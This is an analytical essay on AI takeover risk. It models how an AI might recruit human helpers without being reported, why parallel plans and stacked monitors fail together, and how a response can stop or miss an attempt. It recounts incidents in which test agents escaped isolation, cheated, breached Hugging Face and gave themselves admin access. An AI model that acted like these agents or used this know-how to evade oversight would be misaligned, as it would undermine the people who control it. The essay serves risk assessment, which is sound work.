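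*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) had earlier offered a more useful list. It agreed with critics that the usual takeover story carries too many burdensome details, and set out alternatives at several points in the story. An AI might escape, or its owners might release it voluntarily, to make money or because they trust it. It might also stay officially confined while a company follows all its advice. In the last two cases it would need fewer secret helpers, or none, because people would hand it power as part of their ordinary jobs. This bears on the recruitment objection because it removes roles from the chain.

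However, some of Sotala's alternatives lead to outcomes other than takeover. In one example scenario, companies and governments gradually hand over their functions until they depend on AI. This wouldn't be a takeover under Bales's definition, because no AI actively seizes power. An assessor who counts it as another route to takeover has changed what the estimate measures.

### The charge that nobody can test the story

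In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the three founders of the AI company Mechanize, object to the book's whole method. They complain that one of its three parts consists entirely of the Sable story and that the other two lean on parables and analogies. They mainly criticize the theory that training gives AIs alien goals. They argue that this theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligences but none about earlier systems. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares have repeatedly described new evidence as compatible with what they already believed.

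Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book rather than on the details of the story. They invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and say that in their experience such stories depend on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is reasonable, but it can't settle the dispute, because each side will find the other's story implausible at the point where they already disagree.

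The complaint about testing is fair when someone using the many-routes reply meets every doubt about one route by pointing to another and never says how likely any of them is, because then no evidence could count against the conclusion. The reply about recruits can be tested, because someone who says an AI could simply ask more people is making a claim about *s* and *r*, and evidence about how people respond to requests can show that the claim is wrong.

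Barnett and colleagues also argue that AIs will go through a long period in which they can resist human control in some circumstances but not others, so people will be able to observe problems and correct them. If this is right, defenders would learn from early takeover attempts. A failed attempt that people notice may make the next one harder, although repeated attempts are usually counted in the AI's favour.

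### Twenty plans

Suppose an AI has twenty different plans, each with an 8% chance of success, which is the chance of filling five roles when the success rate is 30% and the report rate is 20%. If the plans are independent, all twenty fail with probability 0.92²⁰, or 19%, so at least one succeeds 81% of the time. A defender could therefore accept the sceptic's low estimate for each plan and still conclude that a takeover is likely.

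The plans may not be independent. In this example, a plan fails only if somebody reports it, because the AI responds to a quiet refusal by asking someone else. If one report leads people to shut down the AI itself, the other nineteen plans end as well. To complete any plan, the AI then needs five people to do their jobs before anyone reports it, and the chance of that is at most 8%, however many plans it has.

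Between those extremes, the answer depends on how often one exposure brings down the rest. Suppose the AI tries its plans one after another.

| Chance that exposing one plan ends them all | Chance that one of twenty plans succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 81% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 100% | 8% |

Even a 10% chance of spillover removes almost half of the benefit. An assessor therefore has to check what the plans share. Twenty plans run by one AI may involve different people in different countries and still depend on the same servers, the same money and the same developer's failure to notice. Lohn acknowledges leaving out a similar effect in cybersecurity, where changing a password after one attack also locks out every other attacker who had discovered it. Including this effect would make Lohn's defenders even safer.

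Plans run by different AIs would have less in common. In another of Sotala's scenarios, several AIs each attempt a takeover despite poor odds, because each fears that a more capable rival will act first. Switching off one of them wouldn't stop the others. But the first attempt would show people what a rogue AI can do and put them on their guard against later ones.

Participants in one online forum discussion disagreed about whether an AI could manage so many plans. One compared AIs to chess programs, which switch between lines of attack far more readily than people do. This participant argued that humans need a simple strategy they can coordinate around, while an AI could pursue a thousand plans at once. Another replied that this assumes planning is easy for AI agents, which have been particularly weak at recovering from setbacks over longer periods, so the first AIs able to threaten humanity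 might plan less than people would. A third thought a very capable AI could have a separate plan for each country, since many such plans wouldn't interfere with one another.

The reply about weak planning is good, but it will hold only for a while, because it applies to the first dangerous systems and agents keep improving. The chess comparison has a more lasting problem, which is that it concerns only how many plans an AI can think of. A chess program can consider a thousand lines of attack without revealing them to its opponent, because it plays only one, but each plan an AI carried out would give people another chance to notice.

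### Common causes

Plans can also fail together without anyone reporting anything. Engineers know this problem from the duplicate equipment in nuclear power stations. If a pump fails to start once in 1,000 tries, two pumps should both fail only once in a million, provided their failures are independent. But a flood, a design fault or a careless maintenance crew can disable both.

Even a small share of failures with a common cause can make a backup much less reliable. Using operators' records, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* that among failures of one type in motor-driven pumps, about 1.07% disable both pumps in a pair through a shared cause. If each pump fails once in 1,000 tries, both fail about 20 times in a million, rather than the once in a million found by multiplying their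 individual failure rates.

An AI's recruitment attempts could be linked much more strongly than two pumps are. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be a good recruiter, with a 55% success rate, or a poor one, with a 5% rate, so the average is 30%, as before. If it approaches ten people for each of the five roles and nobody reports it, a good recruiter fills every role 99.8% of the time and a poor one 1% of the time, for an overall chance of 50%. If each approach instead had an independent 30% chance of success, the overall chance would be 87%.

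When the AI makes only one approach per role, the same correlation improves its chances, as in the earlier example of strong and weak recruiters. A defender who uses this correlation to argue that a long chain is plausible must also apply it to repeated attempts, where it lowers the AI's chances.

Separate plans have the same weakness. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a single problem, such as the AI misjudging how people will react, makes all twenty plans fail. If each plan otherwise has a 16% chance of working, its overall chance is still 8%, but the chance that at least one of the twenty works drops from 81% to 48%. Adding more plans can't raise it above 50%, because in half of all cases none of them can work.

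Lohn notes that large-scale cyberattacks on a single target typically all fail or all succeed, because automated attackers keep repeating the same technique. He expects AI to supply the originality these attackers lack. Whether it would is partly a factual question, and there is some evidence on how similar different AI systems' mistakes are.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they had different developers and designs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while for human forecasters it is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

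With a correlation of 0.77, averaging the three models' forecasts is about as useful as averaging 1.2 independent ones, and averaging a thousand such models' forecasts would be only about as useful as averaging 1.3. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI workers would be copies of a single system, so their mistakes would presumably be at least as similar. They could do an enormous amount of work, but they might all misjudge the same kind of person in the same way.

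The Sable story assumes an even more unified AI. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes the video channel made in retelling the story. In the book, Sable is one mind running on 200,000 chips, which the book compares to 200,000 brains sharing memories, while in the video it is many separate copies. Sharing memories would let Sable learn from each refusal immediately, which separate copies might not do, but one false belief could also affect everything Sable tried.

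These studies are limited evidence about takeover because they measured answers to test questions and forecasts, and a group of AIs that can see each other's failures could deliberately try something different. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from ecology between diversity in what a group's members can do and diversity in how members that do the same job respond when something goes wrong. Redundancy protects against failure only when the group has the second kind. Twenty plans that look nothing alike could still all fail if, for example, banks began to check more carefully who was paying for odd jobs.

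Engineers have also managed to remove common causes of failure. Ma and colleagues count about 33 common-cause failures a year at American nuclear plants between 1997 and 2001, and about 3 a year between 2017 and 2020. A capable AI might do the same, but the engineers had decades of recorded failures to learn from and could investigate each one openly.

Shared errors can hurt the defenders too. Developers increasingly use AI models to check other models, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* warns that a second reviewer with the same blind spots is only "nominal redundancy". Lohn's formula, which makes 25 weak defences look formidable, assumes they fail independently. If all 25 were AI monitors with similar training, a request that fooled one of them would probably fool most of the others. Sceptics who argue that the AI's many plans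 could all fail for the same reason should therefore be careful about relying on many layers of protection.

### Soares's many tests

Soares uses "disjunctive" for a claim about humanity's chances. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts an argument he published in July 2022 with a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith models an AI catastrophe as requiring six conditions to all hold, while Soares models it as having many conditions, any one of which would be enough.

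Soares lists more than a dozen things that need to go right. The world has to allow some safe way of using advanced AI, and a leading developer needs enough time to find it. Researchers have to foresee every lethal technical problem. The organisation that builds the AI has to recognise real solutions, notice warning signs and keep its technology from leaking. Soares concludes that ruin is more than 90% likely within our lifetimes.

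This argument has the same form as the sceptic's objection, with humanity in place of the AI, so anyone who distrusts multiplying the probabilities in one case should distrust it in the other.

Soares anticipates this, agreeing that the tests are correlated and that humanity's chance is better than the product. He also grants that some of the tests trade off, since a good enough technical solution could make up for a badly run organisation. He thinks the main link between the tests is humanity's general competence, which he considers low, citing the American government's handling of COVID-19.

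Shared competence raises humanity's chance of passing every test, just as a shared success rate raises an AI's chance of filling every role. Soares's conclusion therefore depends much more on his low opinion of human competence than on the length of his list. He acknowledges this, naming a rapid improvement in how competently people handle AI as the one thing that could defeat his argument.

His argument also doesn't answer the recruitment objection. A commenter pointed out that the list doesn't include the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Another participant defended the omission by arguing that human intelligence is a poor accident of evolution, which AI should easily surpass. That may be right, but it is a separate argument about capability. Someone can accept that humanity will probably fail to align its first powerful AI and still think that this AI would be caught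 while looking for help.

### Adding up doubtful routes

The opposite of the mistake Yudkowsky describes in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is just as easy to make. Someone lists many routes to an outcome, gives each a small probability that seems modest, and combines them into a large one.

Suppose a defender lists twenty routes to takeover and gives each a 5% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 64%. At 1% each it is 18%, and at 0.1% each it is 2%. Few people can tell by intuition whether an unfamiliar plan has a 5% chance or a 0.1% chance, and 5% seems modest enough. Reluctance to go below 5% makes takeover look very likely when the list of routes is long, just as reluctance to go above 80% makes it look very unlikely when the chain of steps is long.

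Adding up the plans' chances of success overstates the chance of a takeover. Twenty plans at 8% each add up to 160%, which can't be a probability. It means that the AI should expect 1.6 successes on average, counting cases where several plans work at once. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm it does. That is correct for cybercrime, where two successful attacks do about twice the damage of one, but not for takeover, where a second success adds nothing to the first.

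Routes on a list also tend to overlap. Sotala's summary includes social manipulation twice, as an ability that could make an AI dangerous and as a way for it to escape. Both are real possibilities, but both become less likely if AIs turn out to be poor at manipulating people. Describing three slightly different jobs for the same recruit could also turn one route into three without making a takeover any more likely.

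Merging routes is a good check, as merging stages was for Bulldog's chain. A defender who thinks 64% is too high for the twenty routes combined must either lower some of the individual figures or explain what would make the routes fail together.

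## Judging what happens after a plan is exposed

In the strict form of the objection, the stopping chance, *d*, is 1. A lower value makes the AI much more likely to succeed. The table shows the chance of filling all five roles for an AI that asks one person at a time, succeeds 30% of the time and has no shortage of candidates.

| Stopping chance per report | Report rate of 5% | Report rate of 20% |
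|---|---|---|
| 100% | 46% | 8% |
| 50% | 67% | 24% |
| 25% | 82% | 46% |
| 10% | 92% | 72% |

So even a sceptic who could prove that one in five people would report the AI's request would not know whether the AI's chance of success was 8% or 72%.

### From a report to a response

Suppose someone tells the police about a strange job offer. For that to end a takeover attempt, four things would normally have to happen:

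- somebody with the power to act believes the report;
- investigators trace the offer to an AI rather than to a human fraudster;
- they connect it with other events, and so see a plan instead of one odd errand;
- they respond in a way that works before the plan is complete.

If each of the four steps has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, *d* is 66%, and at 70% each it is 24%. The sceptic's argument now depends on a conjunction, so the usual cautions about multiplying probabilities apply to it. For example, some of the steps can be bypassed, since a bank that mistakes the offer for ordinary fraud may still freeze the account used to pay every recruit.

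Several reports can also end an attempt that a single report wouldn't. If each has an independent 24% chance of ending it, five have a 75% chance between them. The chance might be even higher, since a second report makes the first more believable and gives investigators something to connect it with. But if the five go to police forces in five countries that never share information, they may be hardly better than one.

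"Ending the attempt" is ambiguous too. It could mean that police stop one operation by arresting a courier, or that engineers shut down the AI running it. Only the shutdown also ends the AI's other plans, so an assessor needs a separate estimate for each.

### The argument from near misses

Bentham's Bulldog gives a 60% chance of a shutdown because he thinks that before any AI can take over the world, there will be a period when it has much the same desires but less ability. He expects something alarming to happen in that period, such as a failed bid for power, an attempted takeover inside a test that the AI mistakes for the real world, or a scheme that kills a lot of people. He compares the public reaction to the one after Chernobyl, when, he says, people shut down nuclear power despite its very low risks. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* recounts that when Harms asked him for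 the smallest event that would be enough to cause a shutdown, he suggested an AI's first murder or a long-standing criminal enterprise.

His 60% covers everything a misaligned AI might do before it is ready, so it isn't a value for *d*. With five independent near misses, each would need only a 17% chance of causing a shutdown for the combined chance to reach 60%. A report about a suspicious errand is also much less alarming than anything on his list.

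A different reason for optimism, given in RAND's extinction study, is that the threats it couldn't rule out would develop slowly enough for people to respond. Vermeer's account in Scientific American suggests why. To overheat the planet, an AI would have to organise production of a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases without international monitors catching it. To kill everyone with disease, it would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

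This is decent evidence about extinction but poor evidence about takeover. One of the study's critics replied in an online discussion that an AI already in control would be in no hurry to kill everyone. Extinction could take decades even if people had only a week to prevent the loss of control, as in Yudkowsky's classic chain.

### The argument that an AI wouldn't need secrecy

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks exposure would matter very little. In 2023 he described an AI that is smarter and much faster than people, is loose on the internet and can copy itself, but can't improve itself or invent fundamentally new technology. It makes money, hires people and accumulates power. If everyone found out, he argued, some people would demand a shutdown and others would see nothing to worry about, a few of them because the AI was paying them. Companies that profited from its work would want it left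 alone, and the AI would use its skills and leverage to shape the debate.

Mowshowitz thinks people are highly unlikely to decide collectively to shut the AI down. He also expects any such attempt to fail, because they would have to hunt for copies one computer at a time, with no central machine to switch off.

Disagreement would make people less likely to try to stop the AI, and copies of the AI would make an attempt less likely to succeed. The point about copies is much stronger, but Mowshowitz assumes that the AI has already escaped and spread. By that stage of his scenario, it has also prevented rival AIs from existing. The point doesn't apply if someone reports the plan while the AI still runs only on its developer's servers.

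Harms concentrates on that earlier period and is nearly as pessimistic about it. Harms complains that Bulldog wants an AI strong enough to count as superintelligent but weak enough for people to catch. Harms argues that a near miss would save people only if the AI is scary and people notice, band together against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms accepts that there will be a time when AIs are frightening but can't yet take over, but doubts that the fear will mobilise enough people. Harms points out sarcastically that the world did not close all its nuclear plants after Chernobyl and is still building new ones. Harms expects that governments would respond to an attack with an AI-made bioweapon by shutting down civilian research and pouring money into state projects that race one another.

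That prediction seems plausible, but it is more about the risk over decades than about whether one attempt succeeds. Stopping a particular AI requires only the first four items on the list. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all four is 41%, compared with 33% for all five. A government that closed a company's project to start its own might well have stopped the company's AI, but it would then face the same danger with the next one.

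### Eight weeks of warnings

In the best recent test of these arguments, AI agents acted against their developer's wishes and people noticed, though the agents had no human recruits. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, agents escaped the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. They were trying to cheat on the tests, and nothing suggests that they wanted power over anyone.

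OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is the source for the 27 June alert.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The information didn't reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
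| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the agents | On-call staff decided not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team removed their access, and testing later resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI had not yet connected it with its own agents |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection the next day |

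OpenAI had three warnings before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Its staff could easily trace the activity to an AI because they were watching their own agents. In May and June they either didn't pass on what they had seen or didn't think it serious enough to stop anything. In July the security team acted but didn't understand that the agents had been cooperating, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and exchanging messages again. Hugging Face, by contrast, had worked out that an AI-agent system was responsible but didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

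Only one of the four warnings led to an effective response, and that response came after the harm. The sample is tiny, but the result should still trouble a sceptic, because OpenAI owned the computers, had security staff on call and could stop a test without anyone's permission, while a police officer who hears about an odd errand has none of those advantages.

The sceptic's best reply is that organisations learn. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new rule for the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate was made with hindsight, but the rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when doubt was treated as a reason to carry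 on.

A monitor can also miss the same attack repeatedly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports a trial in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught 8 attacks every time and missed 20 every time, which implies that it caught at least 23% of the attacks on an average run. If the runs had been independent at that rate, only about 3 of the 40 attacks would have escaped all ten. An attack that gets past such a monitor once will probably get past it again, so ten runs give much less protection than ten independent checks would.

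### Stopping an operation without stopping the system

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Anthropic's model Claude for 80 to 90% of the tactical work against roughly 30 targets and broke into a handful of them. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

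This succeeded in stopping one operation, although ten days is longer than the whole of Yudkowsky's classic chain. Like the arrests of saboteurs in Europe, the bans didn't reach the people in charge, and Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. Anthropic kept Claude available, arguing that defenders need such models too. Its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. Misuse by others continued. An online index of security research lists 37 tracked groups under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, and the group from 2025 isn't one of them.

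Leaving Claude running was reasonable because people had organised the campaign. In a takeover attempt, the AI would be the organiser, and it could open new accounts after its old ones were closed.

OpenAI went further in July 2026, quarantining the research model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and pausing one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the breach, might be dangerously good at hacking.

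After an AI is shut down, another can use what it gained. Axios reports that on 19 July, a different OpenAI model in a separate test found a signing key left over from the earlier agents' activity and used it to give itself administrator access. Assessors should therefore allow for a successor that picks up where a stopped AI left off. In a chain with recruits, the successor might also inherit people who are still waiting for instructions and don't know that their employer has changed.

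### What governments did

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". The official response was mostly enquiries. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* reported that a technology adviser to President Trump received a briefing and that two members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported plans for a Senate investigation but said the chance of passing an AI safety law before the November election "may be remote".

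Harms could cite this as a warning that failed to mobilise enough people. Bulldog could reply that he always expected small warnings not to lead to a shutdown, and that nobody died in this one. The episode fits both readings, so it shouldn't change the 60% estimate much.

An earlier case is better evidence of whether a government can take a model offline at all. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer, three days after launching them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. The government cited security concerns, and no one had accused either model of trying to seize power.

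People disagreed about the order, much as Mowshowitz would expect. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) describes open letters from researchers demanding that access be restored, and a bipartisan House letter asking for the legal justification. Fortune (2026) reports that by the end of June the government had relaxed the controls and Anthropic had restored access to Fable 5. In August 2026, U.S. senators warned that sudden suspensions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June order.

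This supports only half of Mowshowitz's claim about disagreement. The argument was real and may have shortened the suspension, but it came after the models had gone offline. When one official can give an order and one company can carry it out, a shutdown can begin without a consensus, though it needs one to last. The order was also easy to carry out, since Anthropic cooperated and the models ran where Anthropic could reach them. A model can also keep running after customers lose access, so a misaligned AI could go on doing harm inside the company that built it, as OpenAI's agents did.

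The senators' letter mentions another drawback of losing access to AI. During the July breach, the company under attack had to use a Chinese model for its investigation because American models kept refusing to help. People fighting one AI may want help from other AIs, which makes an order to switch everything off harder to justify when it would matter most.

### After an AI has spread

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise that looked at what officials might do if an AI had already escaped. Participants played senior US security officials advising the president about a global cyberattack. At first they didn't know who was responsible. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through digital infrastructure around the world.

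Participants in the RAND exercise wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Tracing an attack to an AI therefore matters, because officials who get it wrong may spend the available time confronting another country. Many participants thought that current capabilities were inadequate and that an effective response to a rogue AI on this scale might be nearly impossible. However, RAND's scenario assumed that the AI had spread widely, so the exercise is better evidence of how officials would reason than of how likely an AI is to get that far.

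Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers three drastic options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse that would wreck electronics, a global internet shutdown, and a specialised AI built to fight the rogue one. All three might not work and could do serious damage to everyone else. That risk also slows the earlier steps, because officials can pause a test on a suspicion but would want to take the time to be very sure before switching off the internet.

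Better tools for stopping an escaped AI may become available. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid authorisation. Revoking it would deny an escaped AI the computing power it needs. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to use the technology in all of them.

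A single value of *d* therefore hides a large difference. Suppose a report has a 60% chance of stopping an AI that still runs only on its developer's servers, and a 5% chance of stopping one that has copied itself elsewhere. Both numbers are invented, but the gap between them fits the cases above. The average chance of stopping the AI is then 49% if 20% of reports arrive after it has spread, and 16% if 80% do.

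When people report an AI's attempts to recruit them depends on what the AI needs recruits for. The human allies Karnofsky describes would shelter AIs from shutdown, so anyone who reports being asked to do this does so while a shutdown could still work. An AI that can escape by hacking alone might not contact its first recruit until after it has escaped, when a call to the police would achieve much less.

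An assessor can deal with this by giving each role its own stopping chance. In the five-role chain with a 30% success rate and a 5% report rate, a 60% stopping chance for every role gives the AI a 62% chance of filling them all. If the 60% applies only to the first two roles, and the AI has spread before it recruits for the other three, its chance rises to 81%. Reports about those last three roles then make almost no difference, and the sceptic has to rely on the first two recruits or on people being unwilling to do the work.

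## Finding the premise on which the estimate turns

Once an assessor has rough values for the success rate, the report rate, the stopping chance and the number of roles, a single formula combines them. An AI that asks one person at a time fills a role with probability *s* / (*s* + *r* × *d*), as in the calculation for repeated attempts, so its chance of filling all *k* roles is

(*s* / (*s* + *r* × *d*))<sup>*k*</sup>.

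The formula assumes the AI never runs out of candidates and that no common cause makes its approaches fail together. It also gives every role the same rates, and it leaves out leaks by people already recruited and anything the police discover without a tip-off. The result is the chance that the AI fills its roles before a report stops it, and even then a takeover could fail for other reasons.

With a 30% success rate, a 5% report rate, a 100% stopping chance and five roles, the estimate is 46%. The table changes one input at a time.

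| Change to one input | Chance of filling every role |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Stopping chance falls from 100% to 10% | 92% |
| Report rate falls from 5% to 1% | 85% |
| Success rate falls from 30% to 10% | 13% |
| Number of roles rises from 5 to 20 | 5% |

Nobody has measured the inputs for a real takeover attempt, so these percentages are not forecasts. The table shows only how much the estimate changes when each input changes.

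### One ratio and a count

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *r* × *d* shows that the first three inputs affect the estimate only through the ratio of *s* to *r* × *d*. This ratio is the number of people who do the job for every report that ends the attempt, which is six in the starting example. Either cutting the success rate to 10% or tripling the report rate to 15% lowers the ratio to two and gives an estimate of 13%. Two people can therefore disagree about how often candidates refuse, how often they report and how often the police act, and still arrive at the same estimate if their figures give the same ratio.

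With five roles, the AI's chance is 10% if the ratio is 1.7 and 90% if the ratio is 47. An assessor who knows the ratio only to within a factor of 30 therefore knows very little about the AI's chance, and the available evidence doesn't narrow the ratio even that far. The evidence is best for *s*, at least once the assessor has specified the role, because hiring sites and persuasion experiments show how people respond to errands and petitions, though nothing comparable covers serious crimes. For *d* there are a few incidents, such as the four warnings at OpenAI. For *r* there is no usable figure, and the leak risks calculated from Grimes's scandals differed by a factor of more than 700.

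The widest uncertainty is about *r* × *d*, the chance that an approach leads to a report that ends the attempt. A sceptic who says that people won't cooperate is disputing the other part of the ratio, which has been measured better. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty about *r* × *d* by experiment. Companies already send their staff fake phishing emails and count how many people report them, and researchers could do something similar with odd but harmless job offers.

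The same percentage can also reflect different degrees of uncertainty about the ratio. Suppose one assessor is confident that the ratio is 6, while another thinks it is equally likely to be 0.6 or 60. The first estimates a 46% chance. The second calculates a 0.7% chance for the low ratio and a 92% chance for the high one, which also average to 46%. Further evidence would hardly change the first assessor's estimate, but it could move the second's close to 0.7% or 92%.

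*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point with a die. If one side certainly has a star on it and three others might, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from this kind of ignorance rather than from randomness, and recommends methods that report both figures, called Belief and Plausibility. The second assessor would be more honest to report "somewhere between 1% and 92%" than 46%. That range is much less help to someone who has to make a decision, though they can see from it what to find out first.

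### When the AI needs fewer people

The number of human roles can fall without anyone becoming more willing to help, because machines can take over the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, examines the risk that a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize control of a country. It starts from the same observation as the sceptic, that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been an important check on power. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to get away with misconduct. If AI could do all these people's jobs, a leader would no longer need their cooperation.

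Some coups needed very few people even before AI. Davidson and colleagues cite one in Gabon carried out by 150 soldiers, one in Dahomey by 60, and one in Ghana in 1981 by ten. All three succeeded, so they can't show how often such small groups fail. They also depended on other troops staying out, which troops may do because they fear bloodshed, support the plotters or are confused. Counting only the ten soldiers in Ghana would leave out everyone who could have stopped them but didn't. Coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

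A coup by a human clique isn't an AI takeover on Bales's definition, but machines that could replace a general's soldiers could also replace an AI's recruits. And if the plotters' AI only appeared to be loyal, Davidson and colleagues suggest, the coup might succeed for a while, until the AI seized power for itself. A commenter in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion, thinks that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for the AI to do this. The AI would then have human helpers it had never approached, so nobody would have had a strange request to report.

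All this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and most of the routes in the report also require armed forces or governments to have deployed it widely. A later essay, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, argues that Anthropic's Mythos model has already reduced the size of the smallest coalition that could cause "targeted disruption". That may well be right, but disrupting a state is much easier than taking control of one.

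If *k* fell from five to two in the starting example, the AI's chance would rise from 46% to 73%. At zero it would be 100%, which means only that recruitment would no longer be an obstacle. The sceptic's objection would then be irrelevant rather than false, because people might be as likely as ever to refuse and report, but the AI would not need to ask them.

It also matters which roles robots take over. Suppose four of the five roles are ordinary errands with a ratio of 60, and the fifth needs a knowing helper, with a ratio of 0.5. The AI fills all five 31% of the time. If robots take over all four errands, its chance rises only to 33%, but if they replace the knowing helper instead, it rises to 94%. A sceptic therefore has less reason to worry about delivery robots than about machines that can do the jobs in which people would realise what they were being asked to do.

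### A poll on a ten-step plan

In 2023 Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who doubts that an AI would need secrecy, ran Twitter polls to find out people's real objections. The polls were about the same fast, self-copying AI, loose on the internet and intent on killing everyone, which had to follow a simple ten-step plan. It would make money, get people to do what it wanted for pay or other reasons, and use them to accomplish things. Later steps included preventing rival AIs from existing, accumulating power without people shutting it down, and taking control. Respondents said how likely each step was to work if the earlier ones had.

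Few respondents doubted that the AI could hire people, and they were even more confident about this than about its ability to make money. The step they doubted most was stopping rival AIs, which 43.7% thought would at least probably work and 48.6% thought probably wouldn't. The rest only wanted to see the results. For the plan as a whole, 34.1% thought the AI would probably succeed and 49.1% thought it probably wouldn't.

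Multiplying the steps together would have given the AI far worse odds than that. Mowshowitz concluded that people's answers were strongly correlated, with mostly the same 30% or so rejecting each of the last five steps. He couldn't check this directly, because the polls gave him only totals, but the totals are consistent with it. If everyone who favoured the AI overall had also accepted the step about rivals, then about 78% of the people who accepted that step accepted the entire plan. Few people seem to have had ten separate objections. Some seem to have doubted the whole idea, and others mainly doubted the step about rivals.

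Mowshowitz's poll was self-selected, and he acknowledges that the sample was biased, so it can't show what the public thinks. It is better evidence of which steps his respondents doubted more than others. They mostly accepted that an AI could hire people, which concerns *s*. He didn't ask whether the people hired would tell anyone, but roughly 30% expected the AI to fail at the step where people notice it and fail to shut it down, which involves both *r* and *d*. These respondents therefore saw exposure as a bigger obstacle for the AI than refusal, as the evidence on *s* and *r* suggests they should. But on hiring, he asked only whether a superintelligence could pay anybody to do anything, which is much harder to doubt than whether it could find a knowing helper for a terrible job.

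### What forecasters disagree about

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, studied the same question with far fewer people, who spent much more time on it. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions), and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read, debated and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

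The sceptics and the worried group hardly persuaded each other. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The study counted only extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, so a takeover that left most people alive and prosperous would not have qualified.

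The researchers also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's estimates the most. In one of their examples, a worried participant starts with an estimate of 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some question will turn out "yes" by 2030. A "yes" would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, must still be 25%, but the participant has good reason to want the answer. A premise about recruits is likewise worth investigating if it is uncertain and learning whether it is true would change the estimate a lot.

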